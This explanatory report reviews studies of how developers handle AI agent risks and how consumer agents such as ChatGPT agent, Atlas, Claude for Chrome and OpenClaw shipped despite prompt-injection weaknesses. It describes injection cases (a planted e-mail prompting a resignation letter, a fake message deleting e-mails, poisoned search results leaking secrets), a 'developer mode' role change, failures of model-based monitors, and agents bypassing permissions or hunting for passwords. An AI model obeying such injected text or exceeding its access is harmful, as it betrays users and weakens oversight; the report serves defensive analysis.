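Lee and colleagues also name end-user privacy as a risk that developers neglected. This seems to conflict with the fact that 14 participants raised data leaks. The conflict looks worse in the rankings, where 16 participants had a leak among their five risks and 13 of them ranked a leak first. No other kind of risk came first nearly as often.

The developers were mostly thinking of company repositories and customer records ending up with the wrong person or tool, though preventing leaks is only part of protecting privacy. Such a leak can lose a client or bring a fine. One developer, P21, ranked leaks to outside tools first because clients were always worried about sharing details such as ID numbers.

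An agent can harm a person's privacy even if nothing leaks. For example, an office agent that reads every employee's e-mail to find a meeting time may keep the messages securely inside the company and still collect details of an employee's illness or plans to resign. IBM's list included leaks to users and to tools, but had no separate item for how much an agent should read, how long it should keep the information or whether the employee has any say. Participants could therefore rank leaks highly without considering these other privacy questions.

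In earlier research, Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024) found a similar habit among 35 people who worked on consumer AI products. The people interviewed for *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good* saw privacy as protection against intrusions that someone had already defined. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023) makes the related point that companies often treat privacy as compliance with general regulations rather than as a choice about how to design a particular product. On this reading, the IBM developers took privacy seriously where a client or regulator had already told them what to worry about.

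### Who owns a risk

The 15 participants who said that some risks were other people's responsibility often had limited power to address those risks themselves. For example, P8's agent relied on another team's tool, which had a vulnerability in its code. The other team did not consider fixing it a priority, so P8's team had to look for a workaround. Six participants described conflicts of priorities like this one.

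P10 took the risk of errors seriously but expected others to deal with part of it. P10 said errors in a credit-card agent were intolerable because of regulations and the cost to users. But P10 also described the job as making the agent's behaviour as reproducible as possible, left the rest to the organisation, and called regulatory matters "not really my concern".

IBM says its AI Ethics Board and "AI Ethics Focal Points" are the groups most responsible for reviewing the ethical risks of proposed uses of AI. Their review can stop a bad project, but it may not settle which team should repair a shared tool six months later. *Privy* (2025) describes a similar problem with privacy, where responsibility often belongs to a separate part of the organisation and products go back and forth between teams for rework.

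The participants also disagreed about whom to blame after a failure. P26 saw the agent as a tool and suggested that an office worker would be to blame if it did not work well. P32 wanted a way to tell the agent's failures from the user's, so that a company would not fire an employee for something the agent had done. P31's system combined agents from different teams, which made it hard to find out whose agent had failed.

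Shavit and colleagues described shared responsibility in their cheesecake example, where the developer, the deployer and the user could be separate parties, whereas the dispute at IBM was partly between colleagues. The office worker is in the most uncomfortable position, because that person may have had no part in choosing the agent or its controls. Amazon took a position close to P26's when it blamed its employees for an outage that involved its coding agent.

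### Controls that make the agent less useful

Many of the developers' controls removed some of what made the product an agent. Lee and colleagues divide these restrictions into four types, and some developers used more than one.

| What developers restricted | Participants | Example | What the restriction costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 15 | P7's agent now follows a predefined workflow | It can't deal with a case that the workflow leaves out |
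| Tools and environment | 8 | P3's agent has tools with narrow, specific purposes | It can do fewer kinds of work |
| Autonomy | 7 | P18's agent asks for confirmation before it deletes a policy | Someone has to be available to answer |
| Difficulty of the goal | 5 | P4's agent takes on easier problems | People still have to do the harder ones |

P3 put the problem most clearly: "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is." An agent that can only read a calendar can't cancel the wrong meeting, but it can't arrange one either. Mitchell and colleagues made the point that risk grows as users give up control. Taking back control reduces that risk, but it also removes some of the benefit.

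Lee and colleagues make this tension their main conclusion. It is real, but only 12 participants mentioned a loss of performance, while 22 mentioned engineering work. Much of the difficulty may be finding the people and time to build the controls. That would be better news for IBM, because a company can hire more engineers or delay a release, but it can't restrict an agent without limiting what the agent can do.

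Some controls also leave the agent most of its freedom. If people can undo everything an agent does, as P35 wanted, they need to approve fewer actions beforehand. Thirteen participants showed users traces, explanations or sources, which help people notice mistakes without preventing the agent from acting. Six helped users state their goals more clearly. P18's agent, for example, turned a vague request to write a data-protection policy into steps that it could carry out more reliably. Narrow tools can also make an agent more accurate by giving it fewer ways to misunderstand its task.

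The tension is worst when an action is both valuable and irreversible. P31 and P35 said that people can't always undo what an agent does. A payment to a stranger or a leaked document may be impossible to recover, so the developer has to prevent the mistake, usually by restricting the agent or making it wait for a person's approval.

### Why 17 developers distrusted their controls

Fourteen participants checked their agents' actions, often by having another language model assess the output or the choice of tool. But 17 worried that their controls were inconsistent. P25 called the checking model "another point of failure". Such a model can misread a situation in the same way as the agent, and may give a different verdict the next time.

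Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much such checkers' mistakes overlap. They asked language models to choose the better of two answers and compared the choices with trusted labels. A group of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* provides about as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Their main group of ten judges had an average correlation of about 0.21, so it was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

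The problem persisted when Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which were right about 92% of the time on average. The models made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and a majority vote raised their accuracy only to 93.3%. They were comparing written answers, so the figures may not apply to checks on an agent's actions. Still, a second checker may not catch most of what the first one missed, even if it comes from a different company.

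An agent may ignore a rule that exists only as an instruction, as the eight participants who worried about broken policies feared. Fixed rules in ordinary code, like those Salesforce adopted, avoid this weakness. But someone has to foresee every action the code should block, and code can't easily judge whether an explanation makes sense.

Thirteen participants said that mature controls for agents did not yet exist, and ten lacked good ways to assess the risks. P24 had trouble getting enough test examples from a client. P7 had a checking agent but said that it needed more training on the client's field and could not always determine whether an explanation was relevant to the steps the main agent had recommended.

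Some participants gave up more than others to deal with this uncertainty. P31 relied on a disclaimer that the agent might do something wrong, and called it "a crappy solution". A disclaimer takes almost no work and leaves the product unchanged. P7's team turned its agent into a predefined workflow, which gave up some of the flexibility that IBM and its competitors were advertising. If P7's account is accurate, that decision is better evidence of concern than ranking a risk highly on a list.

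## What independent developers and production teams report

Many people who build agents have none of the colleagues, ethics boards or risk catalogues that the IBM developers could consult. *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) reports interviews with 28 people in China who build agents alone or in very small teams. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2026) covers teams whose agents already have real users. The two studies help show which of the IBM findings are specific to IBM.

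### Twenty-eight developers without a security team

Zhang and colleagues found 20 of their participants through Rednote, a Chinese social network. Eight were students, and the rest included engineers, teachers and a news worker. Only one had a background in security or privacy, but some of their products were sensitive. Three participants built healthcare agents, and another, P9, built one for emotional support.

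The interviewers asked open questions before naming particular attacks, so they could separate the risks participants raised themselves from those they recognised when prompted. Before prompting, participants mostly talked about hallucination (a model stating false things as fact) and harmful content. P19, for instance, worried that a curious child might ask an agent how to make a bomb and get an answer.

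Zhang and colleagues argue that the developers mistook these failures for security risks. A security risk involves an attacker, who chooses the input, so a low average error rate doesn't protect against it. A tutoring agent that gets one answer in a hundred wrong may be good enough for most families. But if an attacker finds one sentence that makes the agent reveal its stored files, the attacker can use that sentence every time.

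Only one participant, P2, brought up prompt injection on their own. Eight recognised that someone might attack an agent with crafted text. P24 described a user who typed "developer mode" into the comments and told an on-screen "digital human" that it was now a cat and should meow 100 times, which it did. Eleven had not heard of risks such as model evasion (input designed to bypass a model's defences) or model reverse engineering when the interviewers named them.

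The paper's summary calls these developers "blind" to security vulnerabilities, a stronger claim than its own counts support. Sixteen of the 28 mentioned at least some of the risks in Google's security framework for AI. A developer who rents a model from OpenAI can also leave the risk of reverse engineering mostly to OpenAI. Prompt injection is a more serious gap, because the developer decides which files and tools a hijacked agent can reach. The count for prompt injection is a little uncertain, though, because the paper quotes a "P30" who had learned in company training to counter it, but its table of participants stops at P28.

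Some of the concerns attributed to confusion were reasonable. P18 warned that an agent that can't finish a task by normal means may search a local file for the database password. Zhang and colleagues group this with the model limitations that developers confuse with security risks, but an agent that searches for passwords is a security risk by most definitions. P19's bomb question may be the most important danger for a children's product, whatever it is called.

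### Handmade safeguards and borrowed trust

Twenty-one of these developers tried to reduce risk at the design stage, for example by collecting less data or choosing a well-known supplier. P11 left out a camera feature because users would find it too intrusive. Ten put their agents on fixed workflows to make them more reliable, as 15 of the 35 IBM developers had done. Leaving out the camera and using fixed workflows both limited what the products could do, although P11 also expected many users to refuse a product with a camera.

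Thirteen developers built their own safeguards, such as custom code for encryption or for removing personal details. P15 wrote an algorithm to detect passwords and rental information before they went any further. A filter with fixed rules catches only what its author foresaw, so one that looks for the word "password" would miss a user who writes that the door code is his daughter's birthday. Zhang and colleagues say developers relied on homemade tools because, for lack of training, they didn't know specialised ones existed.

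Outside services got much less attention. Six participants added no server-side controls because they assumed that reputable services were secure by default. Twenty-one rarely read a service's formal documents, such as its privacy policy, before connecting it to their agent. Thirteen admitted that they sent user data to outside services or stored it unencrypted. That figure combines storing data unencrypted, which is avoidable, with sending users' text to a remote model, which P22 pointed out is necessary for anyone who uses one.

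Communication with users was just as informal. Seventeen developers put notices or consent forms in their products, but many relied on WeChat or Discord group chats. P9, whose team had no privacy policy, said, "Perhaps we found them too formal." The team told users that it could technically see their data and promised to avoid looking at their chats whenever possible. This is more candid than many privacy policies, but the promise does not protect the data from theft. Eleven participants said their products received little or no legal or regulatory checking, largely because they shared them in chat groups and on social media instead of through app stores.

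Most of the developers accepted in principle that they were responsible for security, but nine put off security work until the product grew or someone threatened it, and ten passed some of the responsibility to others. P11 said anything on a platform's servers was "their problems and responsibilities". P10 thought companies like OpenAI had more responsibility "because their companies are bigger", and P19 held users responsible for how they used an agent. But P11 also noticed that platforms made developers sign terms that put responsibility back on the developer. If a user's medical details leaked, the developer and the platform could therefore each blame the other.

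Putting off security until a product has many users is a reasonable way to save effort if each user has little to lose. It makes less sense for a healthcare agent, which can do serious harm to its first patient.

### What production teams let their agents do

Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, released the study that December and revised it for a 2026 conference. They received 306 survey responses, of which 86 described agents in production or in a pilot. Most of the others did not say what stage their agent had reached. They also interviewed 20 teams with agents in use, 14 in full production and six in pilots. Every survey question was optional, so some of the percentages below come from only about 30 people.

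Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's insurance agent, for example, looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each task but can't skip any or add others. Only one team let an agent explore freely, and only in a sealed test environment with strict automatic checks.

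Human review was also the most common way to check outputs. Among 31 respondents, 74% used human reviewers, 52% used another language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules, with many combining methods. The 74% counts respondents who used any human review, and doesn't measure how many outputs a person read. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also used human reviewers. In two of these systems, the judge gives each answer a confidence score, and experts check the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The sample helps them find errors in answers the judge scored highly. If experts check 500 out of 10,000 high-scoring answers and find ten errors, they can estimate that the full 10,000 contain about 200.

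The teams used fairly simple technology. Seventeen of the 20 used closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and 14 used models without further training. In the survey, 79% wrote their agents' instructions by hand, sometimes with a model's help. The teams avoided retraining partly because they would have to repeat it whenever the supplier changed the model. A new model could also break an agent that worked well with the old one, so one team kept running old models alongside the new ones. Like the independent developers, these teams depended on another company for an important part of their product's behaviour.

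Reliability was the leading challenge. Asked to rank five categories, 11 of 29 respondents put "core technical performance" first, which covered speed and computing costs as well as reliability. One chose the category that covers transparency, fairness and accountability. Security had no category of its own, so respondents couldn't rank it separately. In interviews, teams said they were concentrating on the quality and correctness of the output, which suggests that security was a lower priority. Of the respondents to another question, 69% said their agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data.

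### Why a short chain of steps is a risk control

A limit on steps reduces how much an agent can do after it has gone wrong, but it does not make the agent more accurate. If a person reviews the work after every five steps, an agent that makes a mistake on the second step can build only three more steps on it.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and a reviewer who spots an error sends the agent back to the last approved point. The agent then takes an average of *n* / 0.95ⁿ steps to get a block of *n* steps approved. With a single review at the end, it needs about 56 steps to produce a clean result, because any mistake means starting again. With a review after every five steps, it needs about 26. The reviewer is interrupted about five times instead of three, but reads less than half as much work.

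This assumes that the reviewer never misses anything. If the reviewer lets through one flawed block in five, about 20% of finished tasks will still contain a mistake, compared with 26% when there is only one review at the end. Short chains help, but much of the safety depends on the person who reviews each one.

The number of steps alone is also a poor guide to danger, since an agent can delete a database in one step. The interviewed teams therefore combined short chains of steps with limits on access. Six made their agents read-only. One of these diagnoses faults in a company's online systems, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, but engineers carry out the repair. Three teams used sealed or simulated environments, and one put a layer of simplified functions between the agent and the real system. Another gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that the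 agent could bypass those permissions when tools and documents had conflicting settings.

With these limits, the teams get less of what they wanted from agents. In the survey, 72% of respondents said they used agents to reduce the hours people spend on tasks, and each stop for review uses up some of the time saved. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately gave up capability to keep control. The interviews support this, but the teams also limited steps to save time, which isn't evidence of concern about risk.

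The survey offers weaker support. Agents still in research or development took more steps than those in use, which Pan and colleagues read as a sign that teams tighten control before release. But they did not follow the same agents over time, so the agents that took many steps may never have become reliable enough to release.

### Knowledge, resources and blame

The independent developers learned about risk from social media, friends, chatbots and their own users, while the production teams had doctors' staff, engineers and other specialists who could recognise a wrong answer. These specialists help a lot with reliability but less with security, because a nurse who can spot a mistaken insurance decision is no better than anyone else at spotting a hidden instruction in a file. Both groups concentrated on failures that their users would notice, much as the IBM developers had concentrated on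 failures that mattered to clients and regulators.

The two groups differed more clearly in how much money they had. Nine of the independent developers said they lacked time, funds or computing power. Fifteen of the 20 production teams belonged to well-established organisations, and the teams told Pan and colleagues that the cost of running the best models was negligible compared with the pay of the experts the models assisted. The insurance team's contract forbade its model supplier to train on patient records. An independent developer usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms or go without the service. P10 hadn't read the terms carefully, reasoning that the agent needed the service regardless.

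Ten of the 28 independent developers held the platform responsible when something went wrong, and 15 of the 35 IBM developers held another team responsible. These proportions are similar, so passing on responsibility does not seem to be limited to amateurs. In the production teams, an expert usually gives the final approval. This settles who makes the decision, but not who should be held responsible for a bad one, and it could leave a nurse or an engineer taking the blame for an error that the agent made hard to see.

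Neither study provides much evidence about how developers view societal risks. Zhang and colleagues asked about security and privacy, so it means little that their participants didn't mention jobs. In the survey of production teams, fewer hours of human work appeared as a benefit. The interview guide mentioned reduced hiring, but under the tenth of 11 topics, which interviewers were to cover only if they had time.

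Both studies also rely on developers' own accounts. Nobody inspected the agents or measured the harm they did, so we don't know whether the homemade safeguards worked or whether agents with short chains caused fewer accidents. Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effects of working alone from those of working in China. Pan and colleagues recruited through agent conferences, an online course and their own contacts, and looked mainly at agents that had lasted long enough to have users. How unusual such agents are depends on the definition of "production". *DEMM-Bench* (2026) lists estimates of the share of organisations with agents in production, from 57.3% in a survey by LangChain, which makes software for building agents, to 2% "at scale" in one by the consultancy Capgemini.

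### Signs of loosening in 2026

The best evidence that people are giving agents more freedom comes from Anthropic's records of its coding agent, Claude Code. *DEMM-Bench* recounts that the longest turns (periods in which the agent works without a new message from the user) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late 2025 and early 2026. These make up about one turn in a thousand, and Anthropic reported that they had become somewhat shorter since mid-January. The median turn hardly changed. Latent Space, which covers AI for engineers, puts it at around 45 seconds, after months between 40 and 55.

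New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic* (Latent Space puts the second figure above 50%). Casper and Mindermann note that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. That may work well for code, which a programmer can test and usually restore, but not for payments.

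Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. In a text reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic argued that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it called a "deployment overhang". Anthropic's staff are unusually skilled users of their own product, and the company earns more when customers let agents run for longer. The argument is also about what models can do, while the production teams were mostly worried about how to tell when a model had failed. *DEMM-Bench* cites a 2026 experiment in which software maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI and would accept a share about 24 percentage points lower than the automated test scores suggested.

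Companies outside the AI industry had moved less far toward autonomous agents. In *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development and placed each company on a scale from 0 (employees using their own tools) to 5 (agents that maintain software by themselves). Seven companies were at level 1, where AI assists a person. Four were at level 2, where agents are responsible for narrow tasks, and one was at level 3, where several agents work together. Even that company needed people to judge whether the output made sense, and one company in a safety-regulated industry required two people to review code. Four companies were experimenting with more ambitious agents but had not been able to put them into regular use.

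One of these experiments was a system for assessing safety risks. The company could not use it for safety work because that work required documented limits on the system's behaviour. Nobody could provide those limits for a model that may respond differently each time. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found that human review was becoming a bottleneck as agents produced more work. A company with this problem can hire more reviewers, limit its agents' work or, most cheaply, check less carefully.

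Surveys from 2026 also suggest that people still supervise most agents. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, in which people verified 69% of agents' decisions. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a November study of a single software organisation, 32 of 33 respondents to one questionnaire said their agent could take actions such as editing files or running commands. Of the ten people who answered a separate question about human control, one said the agent acted unsupervised, three said it needed approval, two said it could not act at all, and four were not sure.

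## Consumer agents released with a known weakness

People who let a consumer agent shop or answer e-mail for them usually have to check its work themselves, while companies that use agents can pay experts to do so. Between July 2025 and early 2026, four consumer agents drew wide attention: OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and its Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, and OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. All four are vulnerable to prompt injection, and OpenAI and Anthropic said so when they released theirs.

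### Why prompt injection is hard to fix

Most software keeps commands separate from data. If a customer types a command into the "name" box of a well-built shopping site, the site stores it as a name, because the code fixes where the data begins and ends. A language model has no fixed boundary like this, so it must infer from context which parts of its input to follow. Training can make a model much less likely to follow instructions on a web page, but it can't guarantee that the model never will.

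Developers therefore add filters that scan incoming pages for suspicious instructions, and checks that compare the agent's next action with what the user asked for. A clever attack may get past these too. Limiting what the agent can reach is more dependable, but it makes the agent less useful, as the IBM developers described. An agent with no access to the user's mailbox can't leak e-mails, but it can't answer them either.

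### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It combined Operator, an earlier agent that used websites, with a research tool and a terminal. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) assured users that "you're always in control", and also told them that the agent's "overall risk profile is higher" because it had more tools than its predecessors and would reach more people.

Altman was blunter on X. PC Gamer quoted him as saying he would describe the agent to his own family as "cutting edge and experimental" and wouldn't yet use it for high-stakes purposes or "with a lot of personal information". He also recommended giving it only the access a task required and warned against letting it handle all of a user's e-mail unsupervised, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*.

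This advice fit poorly with OpenAI's advertising. The company's first example of a task was to look at the user's calendar and brief them on client meetings, and it also promoted connections to Gmail. A user who kept personal information from the agent would miss much of what OpenAI advertised.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports tests of the model alone, without filters or other safeguards, on a deliberately difficult set of attacks. The model ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages 95% of the time, compared with 89% for the newest version of Operator. But when an attack told it to fetch private data and send it out, it resisted only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for Operator. It also refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, less reliably than Operator (89% against 98%). In the launch post, OpenAI said it had trained the agent to refuse bank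 transfers but did not mention that the model had failed to refuse high-stakes financial tasks 11% of the time in testing.

Confirmation requests covered part of this gap for users who read them. In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked the user before every financial transaction and before 91% of all actions that called for a request. OpenAI considers the 91% figure an underestimate because of flaws in the test.

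OpenAI also restricted the agent. It switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent to stop attackers from extracting what ChatGPT remembered about the user, and it limited the terminal's internet access to downloading images and certain datasets. It also added a "Watch Mode" that pauses the agent on sensitive sites, such as e-mail and banking, if the user stops paying attention. These measures made the agent less useful, so they are better evidence of OpenAI's concern than the warnings. OpenAI said it might revisit all three.

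OpenAI was stricter about biological weapons than about hijacking. It applied its strongest biological safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. But it gave the agent to most paying subscribers within days, despite direct evidence that attackers could hijack it. This makes sense if OpenAI was mainly trying to prevent mass deaths, since a hijacked shopping agent usually does far less damage.

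### Atlas

Three months later, on 21 October 2025, OpenAI released the agent inside a web browser called Atlas. Anyone with a Mac could use the browser, but only paying subscribers could use its agent mode. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (OpenAI, 2025) invited new users to import their saved passwords and browsing history. The agent could then act on sites where the user had already logged in.

OpenAI barred the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions and opening other programs. It also offered a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without access to the user's accounts. The company conceded that "our safeguards will not stop every attack" and told users to weigh the tradeoffs. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI staff acknowledged the security risks during the launch demonstration.

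Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a post on X about ChatGPT Atlas. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced much of the post and answered it point by point (Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*). Stuckey recommended that users let the agent act in their logged-in accounts only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Willison thought it unfair to leave such security decisions to users. He also argued that stopping 99% of attacks is not good enough in security, because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

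Willison tried Watch Mode on the code-sharing site GitHub and on a banking site. Both times, Atlas kept working after he switched to another application. His test of two sites doesn't show how often Watch Mode failed, but OpenAI had given financial sites as its example of where the feature would work.

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had trained a language model by trial and error to attack Atlas. The model writes a piece of text, tests it on a simulation of the Atlas agent, and uses a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions to improve the text before trying again.

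In one demonstration, the attacker planted an e-mail in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted e-mail, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. The attacker also found strategies that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outsiders had reported. OpenAI retrained the agent against the new attacks and gave the improved version to all Atlas users.

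OpenAI also advised users not to make broad requests, such as asking the agent to review their e-mail and take "whatever action is needed". Two months later, according to the *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, the company made the agent more persistent at tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of e-mails. A user can give narrow instructions for such a job, but each e-mail the agent opens still gives an attacker another opportunity.

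OpenAI closed Atlas in August 2026, apparently not because of the security problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported that OpenAI was cutting side projects to compete with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said the company was moving the agent's functions into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. It also promised a more capable browser that could handle downloads, which OpenAI had blocked Atlas's agent from doing at launch.

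### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic had started more cautiously in August 2025. It offered a Chrome browser extension to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan and published the failure rates in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. The company had run 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack, and 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without new safeguards. In one successful attack, a fake message about "mailbox hygiene" led Claude to delete the user's e-mails without asking. New safeguards reduced the rate to 11.2%, which Willison (2025) called "a catastrophic failure rate".

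Anthropic ran these tests in an experimental mode in which Claude acts without asking for most approvals. Users on the default settings had more protection, because they chose which sites Claude could use and Claude asked before it bought or published anything or shared personal data. Anthropic also blocked financial sites, adult content and pirated material. Capping the pilot at 1,000 people and blocking financial sites limited the product's appeal, so Anthropic's warning came with some cost to its business.

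Anthropic raised the cap to 10,000 on 16 September (Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome Release Notes*). It opened the extension to all Max users in November and to every paying subscriber on 18 December (Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*). It linked the November expansion to a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, and better safeguards, which together reduced the success rate to 1.4% in a new test. Anthropic still described a rate of 1% as "meaningful risk".

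In 2026 the company declared the extension, by then called Claude in Chrome, ready for general use and reported results from a third test (Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*).

| Test | Model and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | Pilot version, no new safeguards | 23.6% |
| August 2025, 123 cases | Pilot version, new safeguards | 11.2% |
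| November 2025, automated attacker | Opus 4.5, original safeguards | 7.6% |
| November 2025, automated attacker | Opus 4.5, improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| 2026, attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5, best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| 2026, attacks from professional testers | Opus 5, no added safeguards | 3.8% |
| 2026, attacks from professional testers | Opus 5, newest safeguards | 0% |
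| 2026, attacks from professional testers | Fable 5, newest safeguards | 0.3% |

The attacks changed between tests, so the table doesn't show a steady fall from 23.6% to zero. Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 scored 1.4% in that month's test and 16.7% in the 2026 test. Anthropic also changed some of the model's settings, but stronger attacks probably account for much of the difference. People who joined in late 2025 may therefore have taken a much larger risk than the published figure suggested.

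Even so, newer models seem harder to hijack. On the same 2026 attacks, the success rate without added safeguards fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection. No attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers will also look for scenarios that Anthropic did not think of.

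Anthropic used these gains to ask users for approval less often. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) now compares each action with the user's request and allows those it labels safe. Anthropic made this automatic approval the default in the side panel of Cowork, its product for office tasks, though users can switch it off. An automatic check may well catch more attacks than a user who has stopped reading the approval requests. It also makes the product more convenient, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to trust it. Anthropic says the safeguards for a newer browser built into Cowork reduce the risk but "can't eliminate it" (Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*).

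### What a 1% success rate means

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At the 11.2% success rate in the 2025 pilot, ten attempts give about a 70% chance.

Real attempts are not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. (The 63% matches the result for a 1% rate only by coincidence.) The model probably resists nearly every attack in some situations and gives way quickly in others,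 so an attacker who keeps failing in one situation gains less from each new attempt.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, a rate that safeguards lowered to 57.1%. With Opus 4.8, a stronger attacker succeeded in coding too, on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them, and the browser rates were far higher (VentureBeat).

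An attacker can also send one message to many people. If the message reaches 10,000 agents and succeeds 1% of the time, it hijacks 100 of them on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. These rates apply only once an attack reaches an agent. An ordinary user's risk also depends on how often attackers try, which a laboratory test can't measure.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw was free and open source, so anyone could use it without joining a pilot. Morris reports in *OpenClaw Creator Joins OpenAI as Autonomous Agents Go Mainstream* that Steinberger released it in January 2026 under earlier names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot. OpenClaw connects to a language model the user chooses and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It can manage e-mail and use online services with little supervision.

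Part of OpenClaw's appeal was its lack of limits. Ben Seri of the security company Zafran told Fortune (2026) that "the only rule is that it has no rules". Users could give it wide access to their computers, often including stored passwords, and had to configure it safely themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI* reports that researchers soon found software flaws, badly configured copies open to the internet and malicious "skills" (add-ons that extend what the agent can do).

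The company Massive warned its staff about OpenClaw on 26 January, and another company, Valere, "strictly banned" it, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Hires OpenClaw Creator as Agent Race Intensifies*. Some organisations tested it only on isolated machines. In February, China's industry ministry warned that badly configured open-source agents could expose users to cyberattacks. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* described how a poisoned search result could make the agent read a user's secrets and publish them on social media. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, but OpenAI has expressed much the same concern about its own agents.

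OpenAI responded by hiring Steinberger, according to a 15 February report, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026). OpenClaw was to move to a foundation with OpenAI's support. Steinberger said that bringing agents to a wider public would take "a lot more thought on how to do it safely", along with access to the latest models and research. This was an admission from someone whose program was already spreading, but it also explained why he was joining a company that had those models. It did little for people who had already connected OpenClaw to their e-mail. By late February, new releases had safer default settings, but reports of stolen credentials continued, according to SecureMac's *The Clawdbot / Moltbot / OpenClaw Fiasco* (2026).

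The four products reached the public with quite different protections:

| Product | First users | Main controls at launch | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Most paying ChatGPT subscribers, except in the European Economic Area and Switzerland | Confirmation requests, Watch Mode, restricted terminal, no memory | Became part of Atlas, with a logged-out mode |
| Atlas | Anyone with a Mac; paying subscribers for agent mode | Logged-out mode, Watch Mode, no downloads or extensions for the agent | Retrained model and stronger safeguards in December 2025; closed in August 2026 |
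| Claude for Chrome | 1,000 Max subscribers | Permission for each site, confirmation requests, blocked categories of site | Better filters in November 2025; automatic checks replaced many approvals in 2026 |
| OpenClaw | Anyone | Mostly left to the user | Safer default settings by late February 2026 |

### The case for releasing early

OpenAI and Anthropic defended their releases in similar terms. Altman said it was important to "begin learning from contact with reality" while people adopted the agent carefully and slowly. Anthropic said that internal testing can't reproduce the full complexity of how people browse. Their defence depends on four premises:

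1. Real use reveals faults that internal testing misses.
2. Users who have read a warning can keep the agent away from anything they can't afford to lose.
3. Limits on access, and on the agent itself, keep the damage small while the developer learns.
4. The developer fixes the faults it finds before it widens access or loosens the limits.

If all four hold, a gradual release should do less harm than a long wait followed by a release to everyone at once.

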